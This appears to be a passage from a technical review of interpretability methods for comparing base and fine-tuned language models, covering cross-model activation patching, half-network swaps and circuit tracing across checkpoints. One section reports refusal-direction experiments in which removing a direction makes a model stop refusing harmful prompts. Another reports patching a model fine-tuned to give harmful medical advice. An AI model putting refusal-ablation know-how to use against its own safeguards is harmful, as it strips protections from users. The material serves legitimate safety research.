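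Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, exchanged activations between base models and their fine-tuned versions, including on a task where the models judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers could read the right answer from the models' internal states, but the models' own answers didn't reflect it. In two models with checkpoints from every training stage, fine-tuning changed these answers. From the middle layers on, patching activations at the positions after the text transferred this change between checkpoints, while patching the text itself did not. In earlier layers, the text positions contributed in one of the two models.

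Laubrock takes this as evidence that training mainly altered how the models turn existing information into an answer. For a drug-name detector, a patch at the drug's own tokens in an early layer is therefore better evidence than a late patch at the end of the prompt, where detection and use are hard to separate. (Laubrock also exchanged whole stacks of layers, which tests whether later layers depend on changes in earlier ones.)

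A patch can also insert an activation outside the recipient's normal range. If a head's output in the base model never exceeds a length of 10, and the adapted model supplies an output of length 25, the later layers receive an input unlike any in their training. The logit difference may then rise for reasons unrelated to drug names. Researchers can compare the copied activation with the base model's usual range, shrink it to that range and see whether the effect persists. They can also insert a random vector of the same length.

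*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a more specific control in a study of addition. The experiment transfers activations between two checkpoints from a pair of problems that differ in whether a digit is carried over. It subtracts the effect of a transfer from the same problem, which disturbs the recipient in a similar way but leaves the carry unchanged:

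$$\Delta_{\text{carry}} = m(h_{\text{opposite carry}}) - m(h_{\text{same input}})$$

Here h is the transferred activation, and m is how strongly the recipient's output favors the digit that would be right with the opposite carry. Only 15 pairs of problems qualified, so the experiment's design is more useful than its result.

The same subtraction can test a drug-name detector. Suppose we patch the head's activation from the adapted model into the base model's run on the metformin prompt. The result is 2.4 when the activation comes from the metformin prompt and −0.2 when it comes from the amoxicillin prompt. Both transfers cross checkpoints, so the difference of 2.6 mostly reflects which drug the head detected. If the amoxicillin activation had instead given 2.3, the head would be promoting "diabetes" regardless of the drug.

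Finally, a patch may activate a path that the base model never uses. The path's weights exist, but its input hardly varies in normal runs, so it doesn't affect the answer. A large copied activation can send a signal through it. To check whether the path matters in the adapted model, the researcher patches the base model's activation into the adapted model along that path only. If the adapted model keeps its advantage, the path doesn't explain the gain. If it loses the advantage, the adapted model does use the path, but the base model may never have used it.

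Control patches of the same size help here too. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* requires a patch to outperform both a patch of equally many random heads from outside the circuit and a patch from a donor prompt with the same rule but different tokens. If random heads recover as much as the chosen ones, the effect isn't specific to the supposed circuit. If the donor with different tokens works as well, the heads carry something more general than the specific tokens.

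Researchers can also copy only the part of an activation that their hypothesis concerns. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), copying a fine-tuned model's coordinates in a set of "Fourier planes" into the base model raised accuracy only from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying a few directions in which the two models differed raised it to 73.0%. Patching the full activation could have hidden this difference and seemed to support the Fourier hypothesis. The directions that worked still don't explain how the fine-tuned model gets the answer, because a search for differences between the models can also pick up the answer itself.

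### Truthfulness and refusal directions

Researchers can also test whether a direction in the residual stream works in both models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B by comparing each base model with versions trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone or with the full instruction training.

A truthfulness direction is a model's average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones. Adding it to the activations should shift the model's verdict on a statement towards "TRUE", and subtracting it should shift the verdict towards "FALSE". On a scale where 1 is a complete shift, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 in the instruction-tuned Llama model across six datasets, and that model's own direction scored 0.62 to 0.88. The base model's direction worked just as well, which is strong evidence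 that the instruction-tuned model inherited it.

The result was different for refusal. Du and colleagues built the refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned Llama model refused on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Source of the direction | Harmless prompts, direction added | Harmful prompts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
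| No intervention | 0% | 98% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 100% | 1% |
| SFT model | 98% | 36% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |

Du and colleagues conclude that training changed the refusal direction. That is plausible, but the base model's direction had a weak effect even in the base model. Removing it there lowered refusals of harmful prompts only from 21% to 17%, and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 59%. The transfer may therefore have failed partly because the direction was poorly estimated in a model that rarely refuses. It also didn't fail everywhere, since the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

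Du and colleagues also copied whole hidden states from one model's run on a true statement into the other model's run on a matching false statement. Copying from the base model to the later model almost always worked, but copying in the opposite direction often failed. They infer that the old representations of facts still work after training and that the model has also developed new ones. Copying activations between the models on the same input would help rule out the alternative that the later model's activations simply disrupt the base model. The head outputs of Goat-7B and FLoat-7B did work in Llama-7B, so whether a later model's activations work in its base model depends on the task and on what the researcher copies.

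### Repairing a harmful medical model with 17 heads

In 2026, a researcher described on an online forum how cross-model patching could repair models fine-tuned to give bad medical advice. The first model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a low-rank adapter, and the patched-in activations came from the original model. The researcher searched 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP blocks for components whose original activations moved the harmful model towards safe answers on multiple-choice medical questions, without lowering its score on school science questions beyond a set limit. The final set contained 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19.

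A language model then rated written answers to 36 new medical questions without being told which model had produced them. It rated 30 of the original model's answers safe, 3 of the harmful model's, and 27 of the patched model's. The patch reduced the number of unsafe answers from 29 to 1. After the researcher relaxed the limit on the science score, a similar patch in Llama 3.1 8B raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

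The 17 heads shifted the multiple-choice score by 8.0 logits towards the safe answer, compared with 1.5 for 17 random components. They also shifted the science score by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random set, so their effect extended beyond medicine. The researcher calls the work exploratory, and each result comes from a single seed.

The researcher believes that the fine-tuning only changed the balance among existing mechanisms and built no new ones. As evidence, three examples of safe answers in the prompt were enough to make 23 of the harmful model's 36 answers safe, so much of the original behaviour was still available. But the change may not have originated in the 17 heads. According to the post, the harmful training targeted the MLP weights, yet the search selected only heads. If the heads' own weights didn't change, they must be passing on a difference from the MLP blocks,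 and patching their weights would do nothing. The post isn't entirely clear about whether those weights changed, because the first step of the search ranked both heads and MLP slices by how much the adapter had changed them.

The study also does not report the opposite patch, from the harmful model's 17 heads into the original model. Instead, the researcher added a single direction, the average difference between the two models' activations, to the original model. This reduced the number of safe answers on 15 questions from 14 to 9, but adding a random direction of the same size also reduced it, from 14 to 12. Most of the harmful model's bad advice thus depends on the changed outputs of these heads, but the experiment does not show whether the same outputs would produce bad advice in the original model.

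## Testing whether later layers depend on newly learned earlier computation

Patching one late attention head from the adapted model into the base model shows whether the base model can use the head's new output, but not whether the changes in the later layers would work without the changes in the earlier ones. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) tests for this dependence by exchanging half a network at a time. Its models include two made by continued pretraining, one on code and one on biomedical text.

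### Four combinations of two halves

The researcher splits both checkpoints at the same layer. In each model, the layers before the split turn the prompt into a residual stream at every token position, here called the model's state, and the layers after it turn that state into logits. Either model's later layers can run on either model's state, which gives the two original models and two hybrids. Zhou split Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 of 32 and other models at about 60% of their depth.

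To score the combinations, Zhou gave both checkpoints the same prompt without chat formatting and had each generate text by always choosing its most probable token. At the first token where the two texts differ, the score Y is the logit of the further-trained model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. If the base model continues "Metformin is used to treat" with "infection" and the adapted model continues it with "diabetes", Y is the same logit difference as in the earlier examples.

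Let Y(B, A) be the score when the base model's earlier half feeds the adapted model's later half, and name the other combinations in the same way. Replacing the base model's later half with the adapted one has one effect on base state and another on adapted state:

$$\Delta_B = Y(B,A) - Y(B,B), \qquad \Delta_A = Y(A,A) - Y(A,B)$$

The interaction is the difference between them:

$$C = \Delta_A - \Delta_B$$

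If C is near 0, the changes to the later layers have about the same effect whether the earlier layers come from the base model or the adapted one. If C is positive, they have more effect when the earlier layers are adapted too. The full formula, C = Y(A,A) − Y(A,B) − Y(B,A) + Y(B,B), is symmetric in the two halves. A positive C therefore means that the two sets of changes have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects. This could equally be because the earlier changes depend on the new later layers.

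The next table gives invented results for five kinds of change. In every row, Y is −1 in the base model and 2 in the adapted model.

| What training changed | Y(B,A) | Y(A,B) | Effect on base state | Effect on adapted state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers use an existing drug signal in a new way | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Early layers gain a detector, later layers learn to use it | −1 | −1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
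| Early layers gain a detector that the base model's later layers can already use | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An existing signal doubles, and so does its effect per unit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Each half learns to supply the answer without the other | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −3 |

A new drug-name detector can give an interaction of 0 if the base model's later layers can already use its output. The interaction is also 0 if training built the detector in the layers after the cut and its inputs already existed in the base model. The results then match the top row, where no detector is new. The interaction is positive when training has only amplified an existing signal and the later response to it. The test therefore detects a dependency between two parts of the network, but the researcher still has to find out whether a detector is involved.

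### A large change that runs on the base model's earlier layers

OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on mathematical instruction data. On mathematics prompts, its later half raised the score by 3.430 logits when it received activations from the base model's earlier layers, and by 3.275 when it received them from its own. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, is −0.154 when computed from the unrounded effects, with a 95% interval from −0.450 to 0.128. A rise of 3.43 logits multiplies the odds of OpenMath2's token over the base model's token by about 31. The effect was no smaller when the earlier layers came from the base model, which never had the mathematical fine-tuning.

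One explanation is that the base model's earlier layers already extract much of the information needed. By layer 19, the state may contain the numbers in the problem and the operation it calls for, so fine-tuning only has to change how later layers turn this information into the next token. Zhou favours this interpretation. *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training* supports it with experiments that removed layers from base models and from versions further trained with instruction tuning, reinforcement learning or distillation. Removing a few critical layers reduced accuracy in mathematics by as much as 80%, and the same layers stayed critical after every kind of further training. This is evidence that the layers took on their different roles during pretraining, although removing a layer doesn't show what information it passes on.

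Some of the 3.43-logit effect may reflect a general preference for the style of the training data rather than mathematics. On prompts about instructions and formatting, OpenMath2's later half still raised the score by 1.411 logits on base state. The choice of token makes this explanation more likely. When Zhou compared Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's instruction-tuned version, 59% of first disagreements came at the first generated token, where the models may differ in how they begin an answer rather than in which answer they reach.

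The token chosen where the two models disagree can still affect the answer. On school mathematics problems, Zhou found the first disagreement that involved content, forced one of the two tokens and let the further-trained model finish. Meta's instruction-tuned model reached the right answer in 74.9% of cases after its own token and 71.7% after the base model's. The final version of Tulu 3, another instruction-tuned descendant, did so in 80.9% and 78.4% of cases. These differences are small, and neither model is OpenMath2. A researcher studying a drug-name detector would do better to choose the token pair in advance, such as "diabetes" and "infection", so that the score measures the medical distinction.

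### Seven descendants of Llama 3.1 8B

Zhou ran the test on seven released descendants of Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 prompts that included exam questions, school mathematics, formatting instructions, conversation and safety requests. The interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2 to +2.20 for the final Tulu 3 model. It was also strongly positive for Hermes 3, DeepSeek's R1-Distill, Meta's instruction-tuned model and the Tulu checkpoint after preference training, and less positive for the Tulu checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning alone. The seven models share an architecture and starting weights, so neither can explain this range. But they differ in data, objectives and amount of training, and the comparison can't show which of these matters.

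For five of the models, Zhou also gives the two separate effects on prompts about instructions and formatting:

| Descendant | Later half's effect on base state | Effect on its own state | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's instruction-tuned model | 1.018 | 2.070 | +1.053 |
| Tulu 3, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.608 | 0.895 | +0.287 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 1.065 | 2.196 | +1.131 |
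| Tulu 3, final | 1.041 | 2.407 | +1.365 |
| OpenMath2 | 1.411 | 1.052 | −0.358 |

The later halves of Meta's model and the last two Tulu checkpoints each have an effect of about 1 logit on base state and at least twice that on their own state. OpenMath2's later half has about a quarter less effect on its own state than on base state. Reporting the separate effects is more informative than reporting only the interaction, because the separate effects show that all five later halves learned something that works without the new earlier layers.

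The rows of the table use different tokens because each descendant first disagrees with the base model in different places. To compare the Tulu checkpoints on the same tokens, Zhou scored all three where the base model and the final Tulu model first disagreed. The checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning had 29% of the final model's interaction, and the one after preference training had 84%. These percentages are cumulative and come from one published sequence of models, so another order of training stages might divide the change differently.

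The interaction was positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters. On average, replacing the base model's later half with the tuned one raised the score by 0.759 logits when the earlier half came from the base model and by 2.439 logits when it came from the tuned model. The average interaction was the difference, 1.680 logits, with values from 1.25 for Llama to 2.53 for Mistral. The tuned models scored an average of 4.99 logits higher than their base models. Subtracting 2.44 leaves 2.55 logits, the effect of the tuned earlier half when the base model's later half runs on its output. The base model's later layers could therefore already use much of what the tuned earlier layers supplied, as they would if training had strengthened existing signals or built new ones in a form the base model could use.

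### Continued pretraining on code and biomedical text

The results for instruction tuning may not apply to continued pretraining, so Zhou trained two low-rank adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, one on code and one on biomedical text, and merged each into the model's weights. Loss on held-out text from the training domain fell by 4.66% for code and 4.81% for biomedicine. Zhou then ran the four-cell test on the common prompts and on prompts from each model's domain.

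| Adapted model | Prompts | Interaction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Common | −0.002 | −0.011 to 0.006 |
| Code | Code | +0.027 | −0.013 to 0.070 |
| Biomedical | Common | +0.018 | 0.005 to 0.033 |
| Biomedical | Biomedical | +0.283 | 0.193 to 0.386 |

Zhou concludes that further training doesn't automatically produce a large interaction. The table supports this for general prompts, where the biomedical model's interaction is almost zero. On biomedical prompts, the interaction is about 16 times as large and its interval excludes zero, so a researcher who tested only general prompts could easily miss the domain effect.

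The near-zero interactions for these two models are hard to interpret because the table doesn't give the separate effects of their later halves. An interaction of 0 could mean that the later half adds 3 logits on either state, as OpenMath2's roughly does on mathematics, or that it adds nothing on either. In the first case, the later layers learned something substantial that works with the base model's earlier computation. In the second, the later half has almost no measured effect, so the test can't show whether what it learned depends on newly learned earlier computation.

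Small effects are likely at the tokens where these models disagree with the base model, because a lightly trained adapter can change the most probable token most easily where two tokens were almost tied. If "infection" leads "diabetes" by 0.1 logits in the base model and trails it by 0.1 in the adapted model, the models differ by only 0.2 logits, and a large interaction is improbable. An interaction of 0.283 logits therefore isn't necessarily minor. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, the interaction averaged about a third of the total difference between the models. An interaction of 0.283 would also be about a third if the biomedical model differed from the base model by about 0.84 logits on biomedical prompts.

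The contrast between code and biomedicine is also difficult to explain. Both runs reduced held-out loss by nearly the same percentage, so the amount learned, measured this way, doesn't account for it. The base model may already have had most of the earlier computation that the code adapter needed, but the interactions alone can't confirm this. The two domains also had different prompts and disagreement tokens, so running the code model on the biomedical prompts would be a useful control. The intervals reflect only variation between prompts, and a second training run on the same text could give a different value.

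Both runs were also modest. In the biomedical run by Gururangan and colleagues, loss fell by a quarter, though that model was learning to fill in masked words. Training all the weights for longer might do more to change early and late layers together. For now, the biomedical result is evidence that continued pretraining can make some new later computation and new earlier computation dependent on each other. The result fits a newly built drug-name detector and, equally well, an old detector that training amplified along with the components that respond to it.

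### Familiar instructions and invented codes

Released models differ in too many ways to show what produces a large interaction, so Zhou ran a controlled experiment that varied only one property of the training data. The models learned to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML or reversed. One version of each model saw the format requested in ordinary language. The other saw a short invented code that meant nothing to the base model, and had to learn which format each code stood for.

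The two versions had the same problems, target responses, optimiser, adapter settings and number of updates. Each was trained on 1,928 examples with three random seeds, and both learned to use the requested format in at least 99.8% of held-out cases. The test compared the first token of the required response, fixed in advance, with the alternative the base model preferred when the prompt contained no format request.

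Compared with learning from familiar instructions, learning the codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3 4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B. When Zhou used only the target's logit, so that the comparison token could not affect the result, the increases were 2.15 and 4.13. The same outputs can therefore come from a different division of computation between early and late layers. Because these figures are differences between the two versions, they don't show that every new code produces a positive interaction.

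The direction of the result is unsurprising, because the base model's earlier layers can already process a request for JSON but have not learned to connect an invented code with any format. The result was not inevitable, though, because the base model's state still carries information about which letters the code contains, and the adapted later half could have learned the whole mapping from code to format. The higher interaction suggests that training placed part of the mapping in the earlier layers.

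A medical version of this experiment would compare new drug names with old ones. Metformin probably appears many times in Llama's training data, so the model's earlier layers may already connect the name with diabetes. The name of a drug released after the base model's training would be more like an invented code. If continued pretraining taught the model about both drugs, the interaction should be larger for the new one. This remains a prediction because Zhou's experiment used fine-tuning on responses, not continued pretraining.

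### Whether the hybrids are reliable

A positive interaction could also arise because the two models' halves are incompatible. If further training had rotated the whole residual stream, each later half would work badly on the other model's state even though neither model had learned new computation. Zhou fitted the best rotation between the two models' states on half of the prompts and applied it to the rest. The interaction averaged 1.609 over the five instruction-tuned pairs before this correction and 1.615 after it. This rules out one global rotation as the cause, but not a change in the few directions that carry a drug name.

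Zhou also replaced the real difference between the states with random changes of the same size, which produced an effect 31% as large. Zhou takes this as evidence that the interaction isn't an artefact. Most of it evidently isn't, but 31% is too large to ignore, so a study of a medical model should report the random result beside the real one. As a basic check of the procedure, Zhou copied a model's own state back into itself, and this reproduced its logits exactly.

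The choice of token affects the size of the interaction more than its sign. In four of the model families, the average was 1.794 at the first disagreement and 1.005 at randomly chosen later disagreements. When Zhou scored the same pair of tokens at a point before the models disagreed, the average was 0.059. The interaction is concentrated where the two models disagree, so its value at the first disagreement overstates its value at a typical token.

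These checks used instruction-tuned models, so a researcher with a medical model would need to repeat them. Laubrock ran further checks when joining half of a base model to half of a fine-tuned one. Both checkpoints came from the same pretrained weights, so Laubrock connected the halves directly, without training a layer to translate between them. To test whether this was justified, Laubrock measured how similarly the two models' activations were arranged and how well each hybrid predicted 40 ordinary texts. As a control, the hybrids also judged factual statements on which the two original models agreed.

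Even a working hybrid can behave in ways that neither original model does. In Laubrock's patching experiments, a transferred share above 100% or below 0% means the hybrid's result lies outside the range of the two originals. This would happen if a medical hybrid preferred "diabetes" more strongly than the adapted model does. The extra preference would come from combining the two models, so it couldn't explain how the adapted model normally works.

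### Narrowing down a dependency

The test can detect only dependencies that cross the cut. Suppose continued pretraining created a drug-name detector in layer 12 and changed a head in layer 22 to use its output. A cut between these layers gives a positive interaction. With a cut before layer 12, both changes are in the later half, so the hybrid with the base model's earlier half works as well as the adapted model. With a cut after layer 22, both changes are in the earlier half. Repeating the test at several cuts would therefore narrow down which layers the dependency spans, provided that no other changes interact across the same layers.

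Zhou's instruction-tuned models showed no such clear boundaries. The interaction was positive at every cut tested, from 40% of the depth to the last block, which suggests that the dependent changes are spread over many layers. Changes can also lie at different depths for different tasks in the same models. Using hybrids of two models, Laubrock traced the change in judging who wrote a text to early layers, and the improvement in judging negated statements to middle layers. A single cut at 60% of the depth might therefore detect the dependency in one medical task but miss it in another.

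After finding an interaction, the researcher can swap smaller parts of the earlier half. Zhou did this in Llama, Mistral and Qwen, starting from a hybrid in which only the last two or three layers came from the instruction-tuned model. Giving those layers the instruction-tuned model's complete state raised the score by 5.15 logits. Swapping only a group of middle-layer MLP blocks raised it by 1.71, about a third as much. Middle MLP blocks therefore supply a substantial part of what the last layers use, but such a group contains thousands of neurons. To find a drug-name detector among them, the researcher would have to go back to patching individual components, with prompts that differ only in the drug.

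## Following circuits through the training run

Comparing a base model with its adapted model shows what changed but not when or in what order. If the developers saved checkpoints during training, a researcher can repeat the measurement on each one. This can reveal when a component started to matter, whether it grew from an existing one and whether the change lasted. The table gives invented patching effects for three neurons during a medical training run of 20 billion tokens.

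| Neuron | Base model | 2 billion tokens | 5 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows steadily | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Disappears and returns | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Matters only for a while | 0.0 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The steadily growing neuron and the one that disappears and returns have the same start and end values, so a before-and-after comparison can't distinguish them. Steady growth suggests that training amplified an existing detector, provided the neuron responds to the same drug names throughout. If the effect vanishes for billions of tokens, the later detector may be a new one in the same neuron, though another component could also have masked the old one. The comparison would also miss the temporary neuron, even if the model's early medical learning depended on it. Tigges and colleagues saw similar turnover in ordinary pretraining,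 where one head became a name mover and later stopped acting as one.

Widely spaced checkpoints can miss changes that happen between them. With only the base model and the checkpoints at 10 and 20 billion tokens, the neuron that disappears would also seem to grow steadily. The general-text sibling needs checkpoints at the same token counts, because if a neuron starts to matter at the same point in both runs, medical text probably isn't the cause.

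### Learning facts about invented people

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), Ou, Yao and colleagues followed circuits through continued pretraining in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 (124 million to 1.3 billion parameters). They wrote a corpus of short biographies of 50,000 people, about 10 million tokens in total. Each biography gave a birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Each person had between 1 and 27 biographies, so that some facts were common and others rare.

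One fifth of the people had invented details but the names of real celebrities, which the models had probably seen before. The rest had invented names. This let the team compare new facts about a familiar person with facts about an unknown one.

The team used EAP-IG at successive checkpoints to find circuits for completing sentences such as "Liora Shane Driscoll lives in the city of". They kept a fixed number of edges for each model, enough for the circuit to retain over 70% of the model's performance. For GPT-2 small this meant 8,000 edges, a quarter of the total. Two random circuits of that size would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.14, so some overlap between checkpoints is expected by chance.

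The circuits became steadily more similar to the final one. Some increase is unavoidable, because the final circuit matches itself perfectly and neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights. The team also measured how evenly importance was spread over a circuit's edges, using entropy:

$$H(C) = -\sum_{e \in C} P(e)\,\log P(e)$$

Here P(e) is the absolute EAP-IG score of edge e divided by the total for the circuit. The entropy of a circuit with four edges is 1.39 if they are equally important, and 0.94 if one has 70% of the importance and the others have 10% each. Entropy fell in every model, so importance became concentrated in fewer edges.

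The fall slowed markedly after epoch 7 in GPT-2 small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 medium and epoch 1 in the two larger models (an epoch is one pass over the corpus). Ou and colleagues interpret this as a shift from forming a circuit, when training determines which components and edges matter most, to optimising it, when the edges change less and the computation within them improves.

A version of the swap test supports this interpretation in GPT-2 small. The team took the lists of edges from four checkpoints (the first, the last, and those just before and after the shift) and tested each list throughout training. All four lists improved, but only after the formation phase. By the end, the two lists from after the shift performed 54% better on average than the two from before it. For example, if the earlier lists had put the right answer among the top ten predictions 40% of the time, the later ones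 would have done so about 62% of the time. So the new edges helped, but the old edges also became better at the task.

The evidence for two phases is weaker in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. Their turning point comes at the first epoch, so there is little of a formation phase to observe, and a curve that simply flattens could look much the same.

### From deep layers to shallow ones

Ou and colleagues also looked at the order in which layers changed. They sorted attention heads by which part of the prompt their direct effect on the logits came from. They called a head a mover head if the person's name contributed more than ten times as much as the relation ("lives in the city of"), and a relation head if the relation contributed more than ten times as much as the name.

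During the formation phase, the share of mover heads in the circuit rose from almost zero, while the share of relation heads fell. Both changes occurred mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The circuit also came to include more of the edges leaving these layers and fewer of those leaving the lower layers. After the shift, the proportions stabilised while performance kept improving. The team concludes that deeper layers first learn to extract a person's details and that lower layers then build richer representations of the person.

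The evidence for the first step is fairly direct, although the circuit size is fixed, so gaining edges in deeper layers means losing edges elsewhere. The second step is more of an inference. If the edges are stable and performance improves, something in the weights must be improving, but it needn't be in the lower layers. The team also found that the right answer became readable from the middle and later layers during the optimisation phase. Either better representations from the lower layers or better extraction could explain this.

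Zhou's method of joining halves of two checkpoints could test the order directly. The researcher would take the checkpoint at the turning point and replace its lower layers with those of the final model. If the lower layers account for the later improvement, this hybrid should perform almost as well as the final model.

It also isn't clear where the mover heads came from. Relation heads became rarer in the same layers where mover heads became more common, so training may have changed the role of existing heads. The published proportions can't confirm this, because they don't track individual heads. To claim that a detector is new, a researcher would need to patch the same head at every checkpoint.

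### Storing a fact and building a detector

A model can learn that Liora Shane Driscoll lives in Newport News by associating the name with the city in its weights and using a general mechanism to retrieve the city, so it doesn't need a new kind of detector. But a drug-name detector has to respond to a whole class of words. This should include drugs that the continued-pretraining corpus never mentioned, at least when the name has a typical ending such as the "-gliptin" in "linagliptin". If a neuron responds only to drugs in the corpus, the model may have stored separate facts about them.

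In the biography experiment, Ou and colleagues identified circuits using people whom the corpus mentioned at different frequencies. The circuits performed about equally well on the same test people, and all of them did worse on rarely mentioned people than on frequently mentioned ones. The team concludes that the model recalls rare facts less well because it represents those people poorly, not because the circuit is worse. This suggests that the same retrieval circuit handles many facts, and that much of what the model learns about a particular person is stored elsewhere in its weights.

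The models also learned new facts about celebrities faster than facts about invented people. This fits with the models reusing existing name detectors, since the base model could already recognise the celebrities but had to learn to tell the invented people apart. However, the team made the invented names by combining first, middle and last names from fixed lists, so many of these people shared part of their name. Some of the difference could come from confusion between similar names rather than a lack of prior knowledge.

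To test whether a neuron in a medical model detects drugs in general or stores particular ones, the researcher can leave some drugs out of the continued-pretraining corpus, then patch the neuron on both trained and omitted drugs at every checkpoint. If its effect grows for both groups, training is strengthening a general detector. If it grows only for the trained drugs, the model is probably memorising them. The researcher also has to check that the base model didn't already know the omitted drugs.

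### Concepts learned and then forgotten

In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to a circuit when later training moves on to other material. They gave invented names to 1,000 real concepts, such as "dog", and trained models for ten passes on facts about them from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The models had to learn, for example, that an unfamiliar word referred to something that could run. The researchers then trained the models on biographies of invented people, which made the models forget some of the concepts.

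The team ran this experiment on GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. For each concept and checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 70% of the model's performance on that concept. They tested the models with sentence templates that had not appeared in training.

They described the shape of each circuit with four measures from graph theory:

- Density is the number of edges divided by the largest number possible.
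- The k-core measure shows how deeply the nodes sit in a tightly connected core.
- The spread of eigenvector centrality shows how far a few hubs dominate the circuit.
- Global efficiency is higher when the paths between nodes are shorter.

In GPT-2 Large, all four measures rose sharply during the first 1.5 epochs of concept learning and stabilised after about epoch 5. When training switched to biographies, they rose briefly, then gradually declined and levelled off. Yao and colleagues suggest that the brief rise comes from temporary entanglement between the old circuits and the new material, and that the decline reflects a weaker representation of the concepts.

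The changes in shape are harder to interpret because the performance that the circuit must reproduce changes too. A base model that has never seen a concept's name can hardly distinguish right answers about it from wrong ones, so a circuit that keeps 70% of the model's performance has very little to reproduce. As the model learns, the circuit has more behaviour to reproduce and may need more edges. The later decline could occur because the circuit has less to reproduce. This explanation accounts less well for the brief rise at the start of forgetting, when performance should already be falling.

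Circuit density also correlated with how much the model learned about individual concepts (rank correlation of 0.33 to 0.45, depending on the model) and how much it later forgot about them (0.39 to 0.46). Random circuits gave correlations close to zero. Models tended to forget most about the concepts they had learned most strongly, so density can correlate with both learning and forgetting. The correlations are moderate, and the team did not test whether changing a circuit's density altered learning.

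The team used circuit density to decide which training examples to repeat while GPT-2 Large learned the biographies. In this test, on real facts too recent for the base model to know, accuracy after the second stage was 1.9% without repetition. Repeating 1% of the examples raised it to 11.8% when the team chose them at random and to 22.5% when they chose the examples with the densest circuits. Density therefore helps predict what a model will forget. But two circuits can have the same density without sharing any edges, so density can't show whether a circuit came from the base model.

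Another experiment bears more directly on a circuit's origin. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on one type of knowledge, such as what things are used for, and then on another, such as which categories things belong to. They trained a control model on biographies for the same number of steps before teaching it the second type. Training on the first type of knowledge often improved results on the second. For example, learning about categories first improved results on synonyms and antonyms by 64% compared with the control.

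Across the 20 combinations of source and target, circuits resembled the control's less when the earlier training had helped more (rank correlation −0.76). Earlier training therefore seems to influence which circuit a model forms for new knowledge. Two adapted models could form different medical circuits from identical medical training because their base models had learned different things. But the team extracted only one circuit per knowledge type from each model, so some of these differences could be search noise. The 20 combinations also aren't independent, because they reuse the same five types of knowledge.

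### Whether fine-tuning rewires the circuit or preserves it

Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on arithmetic changes edges more than nodes. They contrast this with Prakash and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning preserved and extended an entity-tracking circuit. They argue that the earlier work studied a task the base model already did well, so there was less need for training to build anything new.

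Their own tasks do leave more room for improvement. Full fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Pythia 1.4B from 15.7% to 91.5% on number sequences and from 18.8% to 91.4% on least common multiples, while Llama-7B already had 66% accuracy at entity tracking. But edges also changed more than nodes on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, where Pythia started at 46.9%, so the pattern does not require a weak base model.

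The way of counting changes matters more. Wang and colleagues calculated the change rate over n steps between checkpoints as

$$\text{change rate} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n\,N}$$

where $c_i$ is the number of edges (or nodes) that enter or leave the circuit in step i, and N is the number in the initial circuit. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 edges, and at each of ten steps 50 edges leave and 50 enter. The change rate is 10%. If the same edges swap places every time, the final circuit is identical to the initial one. If different edges swap each time, and none of the original edges return, half of the original circuit has gone. The rate can't distinguish these outcomes.

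Fewer edges and nodes changed as fine-tuning progressed, which the team interprets as convergence. This is plausible, but the number of changes would also fall if the early ones only reshuffled edges near the cut-off. With fixed prompts, EAP-IG returns the same circuit when the weights stay the same, so smaller weight updates should change the circuit less, whether or not they affect its function.

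The team also compared the strongest edges before and after fine-tuning. Edge additions and deletions were mainly in the middle layers. New nodes appeared in the middle and later layers, and the early layers changed little. Edges changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and three parameter-efficient methods, and in GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B, so the pattern is probably not specific to Pythia or low-rank adapters.

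The team also used the changed edges to choose where to add trainable parameters, giving larger low-rank adapters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. On number sequences, this gave an accuracy of 92.2%, compared with 81.7% when they chose the five layers at random. On multiplication and division, the difference was only half a point, 96.0% against 95.5%. Some of the edge changes seem to indicate where the model has most to learn, but they don't show that the layers acquired a new function.

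Prakash and colleagues compared what the heads do, not how they connect, so both results could be true of the same model. For example, a head that passes on an object's position might receive that position directly in the base model but through an additional MLP block after fine-tuning. It would keep the same role even though its edges had changed.

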